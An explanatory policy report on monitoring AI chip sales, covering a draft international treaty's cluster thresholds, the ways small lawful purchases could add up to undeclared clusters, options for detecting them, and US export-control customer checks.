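# Monitoring sales of individual AI chips and detecting new undeclared computing clusters

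## AI chips, clusters and the problem of small purchases

A government could limit the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computers on which companies build AI models. Several proposals would do this by requiring the owner of any large group of AI chips, the specialised processors behind modern AI, to declare the group and admit inspectors. Anyone could still hold a few chips without telling the authorities. This exemption keeps hobbyists and other small owners out of the regime, but a buyer could also acquire chips in permitted quantities and combine them into a large group that no inspector knows about. The question is how a regime could detect this with tolerable effort, and what it would gain and lose by recording every chip instead.

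### Chips, servers and clusters

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model gives good answers. This takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly for this kind of arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples.

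AI chips are not sharply distinct from other chips. Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics processors, and some AI practitioners still use gaming cards, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chip sales excludes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits by total computing capacity.

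AI chips rarely work alone. Manufacturers mount them in servers, machines that also hold ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, typically comes in servers of eight. The newer Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72, and analysts' estimates of the price of a rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. A cluster is a group of AI chips in one place, or on one network, that can work on the same task. Clusters range from a couple of servers in a back room to sites like Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

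Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's total is given in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the rated speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single one at full speed would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. A hundred thousand H100s at half their rated speed would need just under four months.

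Since chips differ so much in speed, regulators and researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define the unit as the H100's speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database instead divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The choice between 16 and 8 bits usually makes little difference, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed on most chips, but it could matter to a buyer close to a legal limit.

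These are all theoretical speeds, and a chip's usefulness also depends on other things, such as memory. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which a count by speed alone would miss. Scher and colleagues count memory as well. The conversion also changes as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the speed of individual chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, computing power that takes sixteen new chips this year will take ten next year and about six the year after.

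### Why regulators watch chips

Datasets, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost, but chips cannot. This difference is central to the case for governing AI through hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Governments can withhold chips from a user, measure them and often see them in use, since large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. A handful of companies also dominate the supply.

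TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designs them. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. The chips are also expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales of Hopper chips outside China at 4 million for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Frontier projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so anyone attempting one has to spend an amount that is hard to hide.

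Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both data centres and chips but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training could let many of them share one training run.

These arguments are strongest for frontier projects and weaken quickly for smaller ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is about one part in 390,000 of Nvidia's $193.7 billion data-centre revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Before cooling, they draw roughly as much power as sixteen microwave ovens. A small cluster is still made of specialised hardware from a concentrated industry, but neither its price nor its electricity bill will attract much attention.

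### From the factory to the second-hand buyer

Monitoring chip sales depends on who keeps records of them. Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products. Records are best at this manufacturing stage because few firms are involved. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that monitoring the production lines may be enough to establish how many cutting-edge AI chips the world makes. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with fine enough features.

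The segment information in Nvidia's accounts lists cloud companies, AI developers, server makers, distributors and system integrators among its direct customers. When a cloud company buys chips for its own data centres, Nvidia knows the user, but much of the trade runs through intermediaries. One 2023 estimate attributed only a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to servers it packages itself; firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the rest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that distributors rarely sell directly to the end customer and usually work through resellers. A small buyer's name may therefore appear only in the records of a reseller, two sales away from Nvidia.

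A chip designer's accounts do not reliably identify the end customer. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers is attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Every stage of a chip's export generates documents, including contracts, bills of lading (the carrier's receipts for cargo), shipping manifests, transport logs and the intake records of the building that receives it. But these documents are scattered among the manufacturer, exporter, carrier and buyer, often in different countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors trace a random sample of chips through the whole chain, because following every chip would not be feasible. Resale by third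 parties is a particular difficulty because it makes it hard to establish who is liable.

Resale matters more as chips age. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically stays in use for frontier training for about four years after its release, and it estimates that Nvidia's chips work for perhaps three to six years. Frontier developers may soon have little interest in an H100 from 2023, but it could still be useful to others. If its owner sells it privately, the two parties may keep an invoice and the carrier may keep a delivery record. But the original reseller, the server maker and Nvidia may never learn of the sale, in which case their records will still list the first buyer.

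### Three servers in one building

Suppose that a regime requires a declaration for any cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A company buys an eight-chip H100 server. Some months later it buys another from a different reseller and puts it in the same room. It now has exactly sixteen chips, which it still doesn't have to declare. A third server brings the total to twenty-four. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a cluster that its owner would have to declare.

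No seller did anything wrong, since each sold a standard product, for around $280,000 at typical listed prices, in a quantity that anyone may own. A company can also cross the threshold without buying anything. If it had one server in each of three offices, it would cross the threshold by moving them into one building, and a fast enough network between the offices could have the same effect without moving them. An authority that monitored only sales would not detect either change.

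Twenty-four H100s are not much of a threat by themselves. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. At half their rated speed, twenty-four H100s would need eight years to do that much computation, while a thousand could do it in ten weeks. A thousand H100s would fill 125 servers and cost about $35 million at the same prices. A patient buyer with enough front companies could in principle use the same method to collect them one server at a time.

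The buyer might not have to bring the chips together. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if distributed training improves enough, someone could train a dangerous model across many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Possible responses include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the size limit, though a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that such training produces, but a competent adversary might disguise it.

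The problem of small purchases differs from two others that proposals for AI agreements often discuss: tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, and finding the chips that already exist when a regime begins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a regime that successfully tracks all new chips has to search for hidden ones only at the start, because no more can reach hidden sites afterwards. That is right if every chip must go into a monitored facility, but not if the rules let people keep a few chips elsewhere. A chip can then leave the factory under full supervision, pass to a lawful small owner and become part of an undeclared cluster two years later. A search at the start would not have found that cluster because it did not yet exist.

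This section covers the further task of noticing when permitted small holdings are combined. The literature discusses it mostly in passing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies security devices that could enforce rules on the chips themselves. It also proposes inspections for chips that lack such devices. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these chips to check that the registered owner still controls each one and that it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster.

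Proposals take two broad approaches. One is reasonable-efforts monitoring, which Scher and colleagues chose for their draft. Governments must look for suspicious sales and newly formed clusters, but they do not record every chip or guarantee that they will find every cluster. In the case of the three servers, they would depend on a reseller noticing a repeat order it could not explain, an investigator noticing the purchases when comparing sales records, or a technician reporting the machines after helping to connect them.

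The alternative is universal registration, in which an official registry records each chip's identity, owner and location and updates the entry after every transfer. Shavit's "chip owner directory" is an early version, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes starting the record at manufacture. Under this system, the third server would bring the company's registered total to twenty-four chips at a single address, if the company had bought all three servers in its own name and truthfully reported their location.

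## The 2025 draft agreement and its reasonable-efforts clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the draft treaty with the reasonable-efforts clause in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do so safely. They think this could take decades. No government has signed the draft, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is still useful to readers who doubt their view of the danger, because Scher and colleagues had to decide how small a cluster a state can realistically find.

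The United States and China would lead the agreement. An international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the records and approve transfers of chips. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the two countries, could veto the inspectorate's decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the fifteen articles. Articles II, V and VI matter most for small purchases. Article II defines the clusters that an owner must declare, Article V requires those clusters to be moved into monitored facilities, and Article VI covers chip factories and sales.

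The chip rules support Article IV's limits on training. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP or use more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The limits apply to every computer, but an authority is more likely to find chips than to notice a training run.

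Under the first paragraph of Article V, each government must ensure that every covered cluster on its territory is in a declared facility. The second paragraph exempts loose chips, which owners may keep outside declared facilities as long as they do not combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments also promise "reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips" to detect any new covered cluster. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues apply this duty to sales above one H100-equivalent.

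The draft gives little other guidance. It does not require sellers to keep records of small sales, set a minimum number of inspections or provide a test for deciding that a government's efforts were unreasonable. It also leaves unclear how the two paragraphs fit together. The first requires governments to achieve a result, while the second requires only that they try. If a private buyer assembles a covered cluster and a diligent government misses it, the government has met the second obligation but, on a strict reading, breached the first. A sensible arbitrator would probably let the second qualify the first, though the wording does not require this.

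### Which clusters an owner must declare

Scher and colleagues call the clusters that owners must declare "covered chip clusters". In the November 2025 text, a set of AI chips is a covered chip cluster if its total speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The total is the sum of the chips' rated speeds, with no discount for chips that work badly together, though the text's reference to "effective" computing capacity might suggest one.

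Chips belong to the same cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task.

Co-location is the broadest test, and the draft defines it only by the example of three H100 servers in one building. The definition does not mention ownership. If two unrelated firms in one office block had two H100 servers and one H100 server respectively, they would seem to have a covered cluster between them without either knowing it. A wholesaler with three boxed servers would seem to have one too, since the chips need not be switched on or connected. Covering the wholesaler is sensible because an inspectorate would want to know about its stock, but covering the two firms makes much less sense, and the parties would have to clarify this in an annex.

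The bandwidth test covers chips in different buildings. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), 25 gigabits per second is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centres. An ordinary household or office therefore cannot meet the test by accident, but a company that connects several sites with data-centre lines would probably meet it.

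The joint-work test has no minimum bandwidth, so it also covers groups of chips that cooperate over slow connections. This cooperation is hard to prove, because an inspector who finds a single small group may have no way of knowing that it works with others, and its owner can deny it. As MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Research that MIRI summarised in April 2026 found that small linked groups of chips, each below the limit on cluster size, could together exceed the limit on training.

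MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, 16 times the H100's 80 gigabytes. While training a model, a chip has to hold at least part of it, along with a good deal of working data, so memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can handle, however fast the chips are. Scher and colleagues had judged in November that memory mattered less than speed, but the revision reversed that judgement within five months.

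Two eight-chip H200 servers have a combined speed of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which was not enough to make them a covered cluster under the November text. But the H200 has more memory than the H100, and the two servers' combined 2,256 gigabytes is well over the limit in the April text. Ten H200s are enough to exceed that limit.

A smaller drafting problem is a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Article II covers clusters of more than 16, but the exemption in Article V describes loose chips as having a capacity of less than 16. Two standard H100 servers total exactly 16, so they fit neither description. Their owner presumably has nothing to declare, since the duty to declare applies only to covered clusters, but the parties should correct the wording because two standard servers must be one of the most common small holdings.

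### Why sixteen

The main argument for the number is a calculation of how long a lawful cluster would need to reach the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half of this rated speed, assumptions they call "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s then perform

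16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At this rate, performing 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double.

So the cluster limit does little to enforce the lower training limit. Someone with two lawful servers can pass 10^22 FLOP in just over a week. Article IV would require that person to report the training to the inspectorate, but they could easily not do so. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. They rely on the cluster limit to enforce the higher training limit, since a prohibited training run on sixteen chips would take two years of continuous running, which makes it "somewhat impractical".

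Scher and colleagues' notes on the cluster limit do not apply the same calculation to post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. They set the post-training limit because many capable models are already public and cannot be recalled, but they think it feasible to prevent large modifications. On their assumptions, a lawful owner of sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. The sixteen-chip limit therefore does much more to enforce the ban on large new models than the ban on large modifications to existing ones.

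A lower threshold would close more of this gap, but it would affect more people and be harder to enforce. The draft's threshold is sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000, and few individuals own that much hardware. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take about 50 to 160 ordinary PCs to reach the threshold. Universities are closer to it. MIRI compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so a slightly better-funded laboratory would have to declare its cluster.

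Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at sixteen partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible. When discussing the timing of the initial search, they cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because other states could not reliably detect them. The treaty is an equally good precedent for limiting a rule to what inspectors can check.

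The limit of sixteen chips is lower than it would need to be just to prevent a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would take sixteen H100s about a thousand years at the speed assumed above. But the draft also prohibits much smaller runs, because its ceiling for training is 500 times lower than the computation used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling there because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

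This trend seriously weakens any fixed cluster limit. To give the same protection, a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After three years it would be below a single H100, and there would be no reason to distinguish clusters from loose chips. Article VIII of the draft, which restricts research into more efficient training, is meant to prevent this. The reasonable-efforts clause therefore depends on a research ban that is harder to verify than any of the chip rules.

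In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could also lower the limit immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change would need the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later figure. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, eight was already the book's "clearly-safe limit". Such a reduction would immediately turn many lawful owners into owners of undeclared clusters. A government that had only made reasonable efforts to monitor sales would not have a complete list of the owners it needed to notify.

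### Newer and older chips

Because the draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number it permits falls with each generation. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A standard server with eight B200s therefore counts as about 18, which is over the limit, as is its roughly 1,440 gigabytes of memory. A buyer needs three H100 servers to form a covered cluster, but only one B200 server. The draft gives a full Blackwell rack of 72 chips as one example of a covered cluster.

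This makes monitoring easier, because a reseller who delivers one B200 server knows that the customer must declare it, whatever else the customer has bought. A government could require the seller to report the delivery. The problem of small purchases would then remain mainly for servers of the H100's generation and older, and for chips sold individually.

But it also weakens one reason for choosing sixteen. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could say that the limit hardly affected anyone outside the industry. A hospital or engineering firm that buys a single current server would now have to keep it in a monitored facility, or move it to one and use it remotely. Article VIII would stop this shift by restricting the design of faster chips, but only at whatever generation was on sale when the agreement took effect, and the H100 was already an old chip by 2026.

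Scher and colleagues do not explain whether the threshold of one H100-equivalent for monitoring sales applies to each chip or to each sale, which matters for older chips. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents. If the threshold applied to each chip, nobody would have to monitor even a sale of a thousand A100s. That cannot be the intention, so the threshold presumably applies to the whole sale. The sale of a server with eight A100s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, is then above the threshold, while a sale of three A100s is just below it. The sale of a single H100 is not above the threshold either, since it equals exactly one H100-equivalent.

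Purchases below the floor could still add up to a covered cluster. This would take 51 A100s by speed, but only 17 of the 80-gigabyte version by memory. When MIRI added memory to the definition of a cluster, it did not mention a matching change to the sales floor, and the two now use different measures. A floor based on a buyer's total purchases over a year, in speed or memory, would fit the purpose of the clause better than one based on single sales. It would also require sellers to keep records of purchases too small to report and compare them with other sellers' records, which is a step towards registration.

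The gap is less serious than it looks from the numbers, because many weak chips are a poor substitute for a few strong ones. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that when hundreds of small chips are combined to match one H100, communication delays and memory shortages make each chip far less useful than its rated speed implies. This argument is convincing for laptops and phones but weaker for A100s, which Nvidia built for data centres and which developers used in large clusters for years.

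### Which tools could find a small cluster

An appendix to the draft compares eleven ways of finding clusters. Scher and colleagues rated each one at six cluster sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one. They gave separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for foreign inspectors checking on that government. The reasonable-efforts duty falls on governments at home, so the domestic ratings matter more here. In the table, "strong" stands for their rating "very useful", and "weak" for "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on". A dash means they gave no rating.

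| Method | 10,000 and 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Supply-chain tracking, including sales records | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| Inspections | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Storage and compensation programmes | – | weak | strong | strong |
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | strong | weak | – | – |
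| Monitoring of electricity use | weak | – | – | – |
| Human intelligence and interviews | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | weak | weak |
| Sting operations | – | – | strong | strong |
| Black-market monitoring | – | weak | strong | strong |
| Whistleblower programmes | weak | weak | weak | weak |

For a single H100-equivalent, every entry is blank in both sets of ratings, and the planned date of registration is "Never".

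Methods that work from a distance are the first to stop helping as clusters get smaller. Satellites and electricity records help find sites that look like factories or use as much power as a town, but Scher and colleagues give them no rating for clusters of 100 chips. For clusters of 16 chips, they consider four methods very useful. Two of these, mandatory reporting and compensation programmes, depend on the owner's cooperation. In a compensation programme, the state buys chips or pays owners to store them in monitored facilities. Honest owners would cooperate, and perhaps owners who need money would too. The other two methods, sting operations and black-market monitoring, are for catching people who trade illegally.

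A buyer who collects H100 servers from ordinary resellers does not want to cooperate, but each purchase is lawful and made on the open market. Supply-chain tracking is the method best suited to this case and the main way to carry out the promise to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues rate it as unreliable for clusters of 100 or 16 chips, so the reasonable-efforts clause depends on a method they consider weak at the sizes where the clause matters most.

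These ratings are for the initial search, when investigators would have to reconstruct several years of past sales from surviving records. Monitoring new sales should be easier, because a government could decide in advance what sellers must record and could ask questions while the buyer was still a customer. The ratings give reason for concern about the clause, but they do not measure how well it is likely to work.

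For foreign inspectors, by contrast, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking and whistleblowers as very useful for clusters of every size down to sixteen chips. The main concern here is a secret government project, which will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels and will involve many people, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues give sting operations no rating because one state can hardly run them in another. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously, and no more than twenty times a year in any one country. Given these limits, a government would be unlikely to use an inspection on a room that might contain three servers.

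The initial search would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. On the first day, inspectors would go to all sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, authorities should have found every cluster above 1,000, mostly from server makers' records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they should have found every cluster above 100 and begun moving the smaller ones to larger, guarded facilities. Finding clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year.

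Article V gives each government only 120 days to locate, list and consolidate all its covered clusters, including those just above sixteen. Scher and colleagues would require owners to report their clusters within the first 100 days, leaving 20 days to find unreported clusters. But they in effect expect governments to miss the treaty's deadline for the smallest clusters by well over a year. Until that search ends, an investigator who finds three unregistered servers will often be unable to tell whether someone has just combined them or they were there all along.

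### The two reasons for not registering every chip

In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that private citizens could build a covered cluster from loose chips. They mention that the agreement could instead require formal registration and tracking of all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent. They decided against this for two reasons, which already appear in the notes to the earlier draft, *Article V Chip Consolidation*. They do not expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the covered clusters, and they expect other mechanisms, such as whistleblower protections, to help find new clusters.

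Both reasons concern the benefits of a chip registry. Scher and colleagues regard a registry as more than the problem requires, but they do not argue that it would cost too much, invade privacy or fail to work. If they are wrong about the number of loose chips or the usefulness of informants, their notes contain little other argument against one. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a later and stricter proposal, called Plan A, for an agreement between the United States and China. Buyers of AI chips would have to register with the government and get its permission to resell them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the rules for pharmacies that stock controlled medicines and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

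There is some basis for expecting few loose chips, because AI chips are highly concentrated in large data centres. This concentration is why the timetable can cover most chips in the first days while leaving most clusters for later. Scher and colleagues support it with a statistical curve they fitted to data on AI supercomputers. The curve is good evidence about large sites but much weaker evidence about two servers in a back room, which no survey of supercomputers would include. They give no estimate of the number of loose chips, though elsewhere they put the number of H100s smuggled into China at between 100,000 and a million.

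Even a small share of unaccounted-for chips could be a large number. If one per cent of the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia has sold outside China were unaccounted for, that would be 40,000 chips, and seventeen H100s are enough to make a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument when they explain why a regime cannot ignore old chips and monitor only new ones. They write that the danger comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total. The same applies to any chips that the completed catalogue misses.

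Their expectation is more plausible for a cluster of a thousand chips than for one of seventeen. Someone who wanted a thousand H100s from a scattered stock of 40,000 would have to find and persuade many sellers, since few would have more than sixteen to offer, and the attempt would affect prices and attract attention. A small stock of loose chips therefore protects well against the large clusters that could pass the main training limit within weeks, but poorly against the smallest ones.

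The draft's own evidence gives less support to its reliance on whistleblowers. The domestic ratings list whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful at every size. Article X offers generous protections. Informants and their families could receive asylum, and contracts that forbid disclosure would be void. But these protections help only if somebody knows of a violation and recognises it as one. Many people would know about a thousand chips, because they need technicians, a building with a strong power supply and regular repairs, whereas one person can install three servers. A contractor who connects the third would have to notice the other two and know that together they exceed a legal limit. The smuggling cases described later cover what real informants have revealed about hidden chips.

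### Transfers that the draft already tracks

The decision against a registry is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. Article V, paragraph 6, requires governments to give the inspectorate at least 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international". The transfer may go ahead only after the inspectorate approves it, and inspectors may watch. Article VI, paragraph 4, allows sales and transfers of AI chips only if the inspectorate authorises and tracks them. The inspectorate would normally approve sales within the coalition, but it would still keep a record of them.

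Neither paragraph sets a minimum size. Read literally, they apply to a student who sells one used H100, and perhaps to one who sells a gaming card, since the draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and any hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. The inspectorate would then have a record of every lawful sale. This would be most of a chip registry, missing only the chips that small owners already had at the start and never sold. It would also contradict the notes, in which Scher and colleagues say they chose not to track all sales.

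Article VI goes further for new chips. Under its first paragraph, the inspectorate monitors each chip from manufacture until its installation in a declared covered cluster. If every new chip must end up in such a cluster, no new chip can lawfully become loose. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument for searching only at the start would then be nearly right, since the remaining danger would come from old loose chips that somebody later combined. But Scher and colleagues probably did not mean to end all sales of new AI chips to small owners, because they present the threshold of sixteen as a way to leave such owners alone.

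Paragraph 6 could also be read more narrowly, as covering only transfers into, out of or between declared facilities. The duties to give notice and obtain approval fall on governments, and most of Article V concerns chips in such facilities. On this reading, private sales of individual chips would be left to the reasonable-efforts clause, and no paragraph would be redundant. But it fits less well with the broad wording of Article VI and with MIRI's statement that the inspectorate would "at minimum" track sales of advanced AI chips and have to approve them.

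Under the literal reading, the inspectorate has approved and recorded all three sales to the buyer of three H100 servers. It needs only to add them up, although the draft doesn't require it to keep a total for each buyer. Under the narrower reading, whether the inspectorate has records depends on where the servers came from. If a declared data centre sold them while replacing its equipment, the inspectorate has a record of each. If the buyer got them from three small firms that had owned them since before the agreement, there may be no official record, and discovery depends on reasonable efforts.

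On the narrower reading, full registration would add to the draft an initial list of the loose chips that people already own and a record of each later sale between small owners. This is much less work than building a registry from nothing, because the factories and large data centres would already be reporting. It might also be needed only temporarily. If new chips went only to declared clusters, the stock of loose ones would shrink within a few years as they wore out. But if small owners could go on buying new chips, those purchases would replenish the stock, and governments would have to monitor it for as long as the agreement lasted.

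## Customer checks by chip sellers under US export controls

The draft agreement does not specify what governments should require of chip sellers, and US export law is the closest existing model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, and it relies on sellers to notice customers who might pass them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The sellers' checks are a working example of reasonable-efforts monitoring. BIS uses them to learn whether a chip will reach a forbidden user or country, while a government enforcing the draft agreement would also need to know how many other chips the buyer has.

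### What the law requires of a seller

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). The same rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and changes of user or use within a foreign country. A sale between two American companies needs no licence, but the seller breaks the law if it goes ahead knowing that the customer means to export the chips illegally.

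Some duties apply whatever the seller knew. If a company ships a chip without a required licence, BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. Other duties depend on "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS may infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, expects BIS to use this part of the definition more often.

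The "Know Your Customer" guidance, an annex to the regulations, sets out what a seller must do in an ordinary sale. If nothing about the sale looks suspicious, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If the seller notices a warning sign, it must ask about the use, the user and the destination. A seller who is still worried after asking should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling a customer not to mention where the chips are going.

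Sellers also collect signed statements from their customers. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS suggests asking for the customer's line of business, the addresses where the chips will be delivered and installed, where its parent company is headquartered, and whether it will use, stock, rent out or resell the chips. A customer who plans to resell should name the next buyer. New customers should supply a business licence. A data centre should confirm in writing that the user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS also advises suppliers to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor.

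These steps are recommendations. Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in every case and that omitting one is not decisive. But a seller that skipped most of them would struggle to argue later that it had not avoided learning the facts.

### The warning signs of May 2025

The same guidance lists eleven warning signs specific to AI chips. Four concern who the customer is: the company has little or no presence online, its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, its address matches or adjoins that of a party on a government blacklist, and the supposed user's address is that of a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. The list also includes cases where the seller cannot determine where the customer or its parent is headquartered, or where the chips will be installed.

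An order is also suspicious if it is going to a private home and is too large for personal use, or if the final recipient, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, would not normally need many AI chips. A delivery address in a country to which exports require a licence is a warning sign in itself. It is also a warning sign if a data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space, or if a cloud company cannot confirm that none of its users has headquarters in China.

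The remaining two concern the customer's history. One is that the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. The other is that it received some before then and many more afterwards. Almost every growing AI company in the world fits one of these descriptions, so they can do little to separate smugglers from other customers. Sellers also mostly lack the information needed to apply them. A distributor knows its own sales to a customer, but it can't tell whether the customer's total purchases have risen unless the customer or the government tells it.

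The eleven signs do not include the customer already having chips from other sellers. That is reasonable for export control, because smuggling even one server is illegal. BIS does advise sellers to look harder at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, which is enough power for roughly 8,000 H100s, excluding cooling. A cluster just above the draft agreement's limit of sixteen would need only about 20 kilowatts.

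### Foreign subsidiaries and the current rules

In May 2025 BIS also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration had issued that January. Sellers had already needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced AI chips to any company with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the unit buying them was elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so some sellers wondered whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule.

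BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) added in June that the requirement also covers servers containing the chips. Data-centre operators otherwise complying with the regulations could keep using the chips they had. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS can punish unlicensed sales without proving that the seller knew who owned the buyer.

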